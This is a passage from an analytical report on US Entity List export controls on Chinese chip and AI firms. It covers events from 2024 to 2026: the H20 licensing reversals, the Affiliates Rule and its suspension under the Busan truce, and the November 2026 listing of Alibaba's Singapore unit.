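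### Who was left out, and how China answered

The most notable company left off the list was CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. BIS gave no reason in the rule, and the question of listing CXMT came up again under Trump. BIS also left out AMEC, another major toolmaker, but removed it from a program that had let suppliers ship to it without individual licenses. AMEC had asked to leave the program.

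The package still affected CXMT, because BIS also rewrote its country-wide definition of advanced DRAM. The old definition covered chips at 18 nanometers or less, an industry measure of circuit size. The new one covers chips with memory cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. If a CXMT plant makes such chips, its suppliers need licenses even though the company is not on the Entity List. A listing would also have covered ordinary equipment for its less advanced plants.

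Investors seem to have expected harsher rules. Shares in the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA rose on the day of the announcement, according to The Columbian. ASML, the Dutch lithography company, said it expected no direct material effect on its business in 2024.

China responded within a day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips or defense equipment. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub, the ban also covered superhard materials, and China planned to review graphite exports more strictly and to ban exports of dual-use goods for American military use. Because US manufacturers depended on China for some of these materials, it could respond without targeting individual American companies.

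### January 2025: Sophgo and Zhipu AI

A foundry may not know who its customer is really buying for. Entity List footnotes could not solve this problem, and the last Biden listings addressed it. In October 2024, Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

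BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025. On January 15, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) also announced a country-wide rule on the checks foundries must make. The rule required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip was restricted unless a trusted designer or packaging company could show otherwise.

BIS also listed Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops large language models, saying its research advanced China's military modernization. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The listing extended the policy from companies that make AI chips to one that uses them.

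Trump took office five days after the foundry rule. In December, Morgan Lewis had told clients not to expect the new administration to relax the chip controls, because both parties supported them.

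## Trump's second term: new listings, the H20 reversals and the truce with China

At first, the second Trump administration used the Entity List much as Biden's had, and for similar reasons. On March 25, 2025, BIS added 80 entities, more than 50 of them based in China, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The largest group in BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) is 27 Chinese entities that had acquired or tried to acquire American goods for China's military modernization, including work on hypersonic weapons. BIS listed seven more over quantum technology and two for selling products to listed parties such as Huawei.

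Another 12 additions, 11 in China and one in Taiwan, concerned AI and supercomputers. BIS gave all 12 a footnote 4 designation, so the license requirement also covered many foreign-made chips. Six were the Inspur subsidiaries, which BIS said had helped their parent develop supercomputers for military use. Four others had provided manufacturing capacity to Sugon, a server maker on the list since 2019. BIS said the last two, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes".

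The academy said it was "shocked that a private non-profit scientific research institution has been added" and that the decision had no factual basis. BIS explained the academy's listing in two sentences and published no evidence, so outsiders have little basis for judging which account is right. China's Foreign Ministry called the additions an abuse of export controls meant to "unjustly suppress Chinese enterprises".

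BIS added no other entities until September, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. expands entity list to counter military support and trade diversion* (2025). The table lists that round and the later ones covered here.

| In effect from | Additions | In China | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 25, 2025 | 80 | More than 50 | Military modernization, AI and supercomputers, quantum technology |
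| September 12, 2025 | 32 | 23 | Military chips, quantum and space technology, supplying listed companies |
| October 8, 2025 | 29 | 19 | Supplying Iran and armed groups it backs |
| November 23, 2026 | 7 | 0 | Risk of diverting advanced AI chips |

The September round included Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and several related companies, which BIS said directly supplied China's military, government and security services. It also included two companies for buying American chipmaking equipment for two listed SMIC subsidiaries without the required license, a more specific charge than most listings contain.

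The October round mostly concerned supplies to Iran and its proxies, not China's own technology. BIS listed 15 suppliers in China for helping to procure American electronic components found in drones operated by Iranian proxies, including the Houthis and Hamas. Two of the 15 belonged to Arrow Electronics, an American distributor. BIS also listed three Hong Kong addresses linked to an Iranian procurement network, so exporters needed a license to send many goods to any company at those addresses.

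### The H20 reversals

While BIS was adding companies to the Entity List, the administration repeatedly changed its policy on the H20 chip. Those decisions concerned export licensing for the chip and did not add any companies to the list.

After the April 2025 letter, Nvidia needed a license to sell the H20 in China. In July, the company said officials had assured it that they would grant licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters the change was part of a trade deal involving Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the newly licensed chips. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. BIS replaced the presumption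 of denial for such chips with case-by-case review in January 2026.

Lutnick defended the H20 sales by arguing that Chinese developers should come to depend on American technology. A group of former officials and security experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, disagreed. In a July 2025 letter, they called the reversal a strategic misstep that endangered America's lead in AI. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether withholding the chip would slow Chinese AI companies more than it would help Chinese chipmakers. The revenue share does not support either argument, since a payment to the Treasury would not make a dangerous sale safer.

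Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in a single quarter of 2026, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). At the end of 2026, US policy was more permissive than it had been in April 2025, but Nvidia was not using its permission to sell these chips to China.

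### The Affiliates Rule

On September 29, 2025, BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. It was the largest single change to the list's reach since the Huawei rules of 2020.

The rule added together the stakes of different listed owners. If one listed firm held 30 percent of a cloud company in Shenzhen and another held 25 percent, the rule covered the cloud company because together they owned more than half. If the two owners faced different terms, the stricter ones applied. If only one of them had a footnote 4 designation, the foreign direct product rule attached to that footnote still applied to the cloud company.

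The rule also applied down a chain of ownership. If the cloud company owned half of a data center operator, the rule would cover the operator too, even though the two listed firms' combined economic interest in it would be only 27.5 percent (half of 55).

BIS borrowed the 50 percent test from the Treasury, which has long applied it to sanctions, and reasoned that exporters already knew how to use it. Exporters could no longer rely on checking names against a published list. They had to find out who owned their customers, and BIS warned that it could hold them liable even for an honest mistake. An exporter that knew a listed party owned part of a customer, but not how much, had to determine the share, get a license or find an exception that applied. A significant stake below 50 percent did not trigger the rule, but BIS told exporters to treat it as a warning sign.

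The End-User Review Committee could exempt particular affiliates, including at their request. A temporary general license also let suppliers continue some business, including with affiliates in specified allied countries and with certain joint ventures headquartered in the United States or those countries.

Reports put the number of companies affected at nearly 20,000. When BIS suspended the rule, it estimated that exporters would submit 245 fewer license applications over the year. Many affiliates of listed companies probably buy nothing that is subject to the EAR, so not all of the 20,000 were losing American suppliers. But an exporter facing a presumption of denial will often drop the customer without applying, so the number of applications is a poor guide to how much trade the rule would have stopped.

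### The exchange at Busan

China responded on October 9, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, with new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Some of the controls resembled American rules. China would require licenses for certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It would also generally refuse licenses for companies at least 50 percent owned by parties on its control lists.

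China's Commerce Ministry blamed the United States for the escalation. It said Washington had introduced a series of restrictions in the weeks after trade talks in Madrid, and the Affiliates Rule affected thousands of Chinese companies, according to the ministry. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to a truce.

The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year from November 10, 2025, and China committed to suspending its October export controls for the same period, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, a note by Egan, Fisch and colleagues from the law firm Skadden. As part of the wider deal, the White House said, the United States also halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl and suspended new port fees on Chinese ships. China agreed to buy American soybeans, suspend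 its retaliatory tariffs and issue general licenses for exports of rare earths and several other minerals to American users.

The administration defended the truce by citing the need for these minerals. American manufacturers could not quickly replace Chinese rare earths, and the October controls threatened companies well outside the chip industry. The measures each government gave up were also recent. The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks, and much of the Chinese package had not yet taken effect. On that view, the United States returned to its mid-September position and kept every existing listing.

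BIS's own reasoning makes the concession harder to defend. In the Affiliates Rule, BIS had concluded that its old approach to subsidiaries was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security or foreign policy interests, yet it restored that approach six weeks later. In the suspension notice, it neither withdrew this conclusion nor mentioned China, and it said it would keep evaluating the issue during the year. The suspension also went further than a deal with China required. As Egan and colleagues point out, it applied to affiliates of listed companies from every country, so a subsidiary of a listed Russian company benefited too.

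During trade talks in his first term, Trump had discussed relief for two individual companies, ZTE and Huawei. At Busan he agreed to suspend a general rule about how the whole list works in exchange for concessions. China then had reason to expect that rare-earth controls could win further changes, although the United States could also expect concessions for suspending a rule it had only just introduced.

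### Arrow's removal on the same day

BIS removed Arrow's China unit from the list 33 days after adding it, on the day the suspension took effect. BIS's stated reasons concerned only Arrow's corporate ties and compliance, though the timing might suggest that the removal was part of the truce.

The details support that explanation. BIS also removed six aliases from the entry for Arrow's Hong Kong unit but left the unit itself on the list. The 13 other suppliers that BIS had listed in October over drone parts also stayed. A subsidiary of an American distributor would have been an odd choice for a gesture to Beijing.

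### Approved listings that BIS did not publish

The truce seems to have affected new listings too, although the White House did not mention them in its account of the American commitments. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the administration was holding back more than 100 already approved listings, including those of the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, which Biden's officials had left out of their December 2024 package. Reuters also reported that BIS had made no additions since October 2025.

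Such a delay matters because a listing binds exporters only once Commerce publishes it. The committee's voting rule normally favors restriction, but it loses that effect if approved additions can go unpublished indefinitely. A delay is also harder for Congress or the public to challenge than a removal, because the government doesn't announce it.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. China answered the December 2024 package within a day by banning exports of several minerals, and a hundred new listings might have ended the truce. The country-wide controls also remained in place, so CXMT's suppliers needed licenses for its most advanced plants and DeepSeek could not freely import the best AI chips. But a listing would also have covered ordinary equipment and software. Waiting let the companies keep buying these goods for months after officials had decided they shouldn't, which was a drawback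 if the committee was right about the risks they posed.

Both governments kept using other lists despite the truce. On June 22, 2026, China barred its exporters from supplying dual-use goods to ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson calling the ban a response to Washington's expansion of a separate list of companies it links to China's military. Beijing presented the ban on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, much as Washington presents its own restrictions.

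### November 2026: a two-month extension and seven listings

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on November 9, 2026. Under BIS's 2025 notice, the rule would return automatically the next day unless the agency acted. BIS filed an extension on November 5. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until January 10, 2027, and gives no reason for that date. China also extended its own suspension by two months.

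A two-month extension was of little use to exporters. Companies that had spent the year tracing their customers' ownership could not safely stop, because the rule might return in January. But the extension let negotiators keep the concession available for another round of bargaining.

BIS was still tightening controls on items, with a country-wide rule that month on remote access to AI chips. On November 23, it also added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Six belonged to the group around Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The seventh was Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. BIS cited a significant risk that the companies were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users, and set a presumption of denial, according to *US blacklists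 Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" in a statement quoted by Liang (2026) in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. It said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would "seek all legal avenues" to defend itself. Even if Apex never diverted chips, it could still meet the test for listing, because BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a significant risk exists.

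Most of the public evidence concerns money. Corporate records cited by Bloomberg show that Apex agreed to buy services from Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance that June. Customs records show that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that Megaspeed was to rent computing power to Alibaba and that the payment was a deposit. Stanciuc notes that such deposits are standard for companies that rent out AI chips, because they wait for a guaranteed customer before buying hardware.

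These records suggest that Alibaba's money helped Megaspeed buy the chips. They don't show that anyone moved the chips to China, since a customer can rent computing power from a data center in another country. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear what specific findings had led Commerce to list Apex.

The listing also came after Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to US authorities cited by Liang. The listing added a license requirement for other suppliers and for less sensitive American goods.

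BIS named Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and then Megaspeed and its subsidiaries one by one. If the Affiliates Rule had not been suspended, listing Swiftdata would have automatically covered every company in which it held at least half the shares, including any it set up later. The rule would not have affected Alibaba, because it does not extend restrictions from a subsidiary to its parent.
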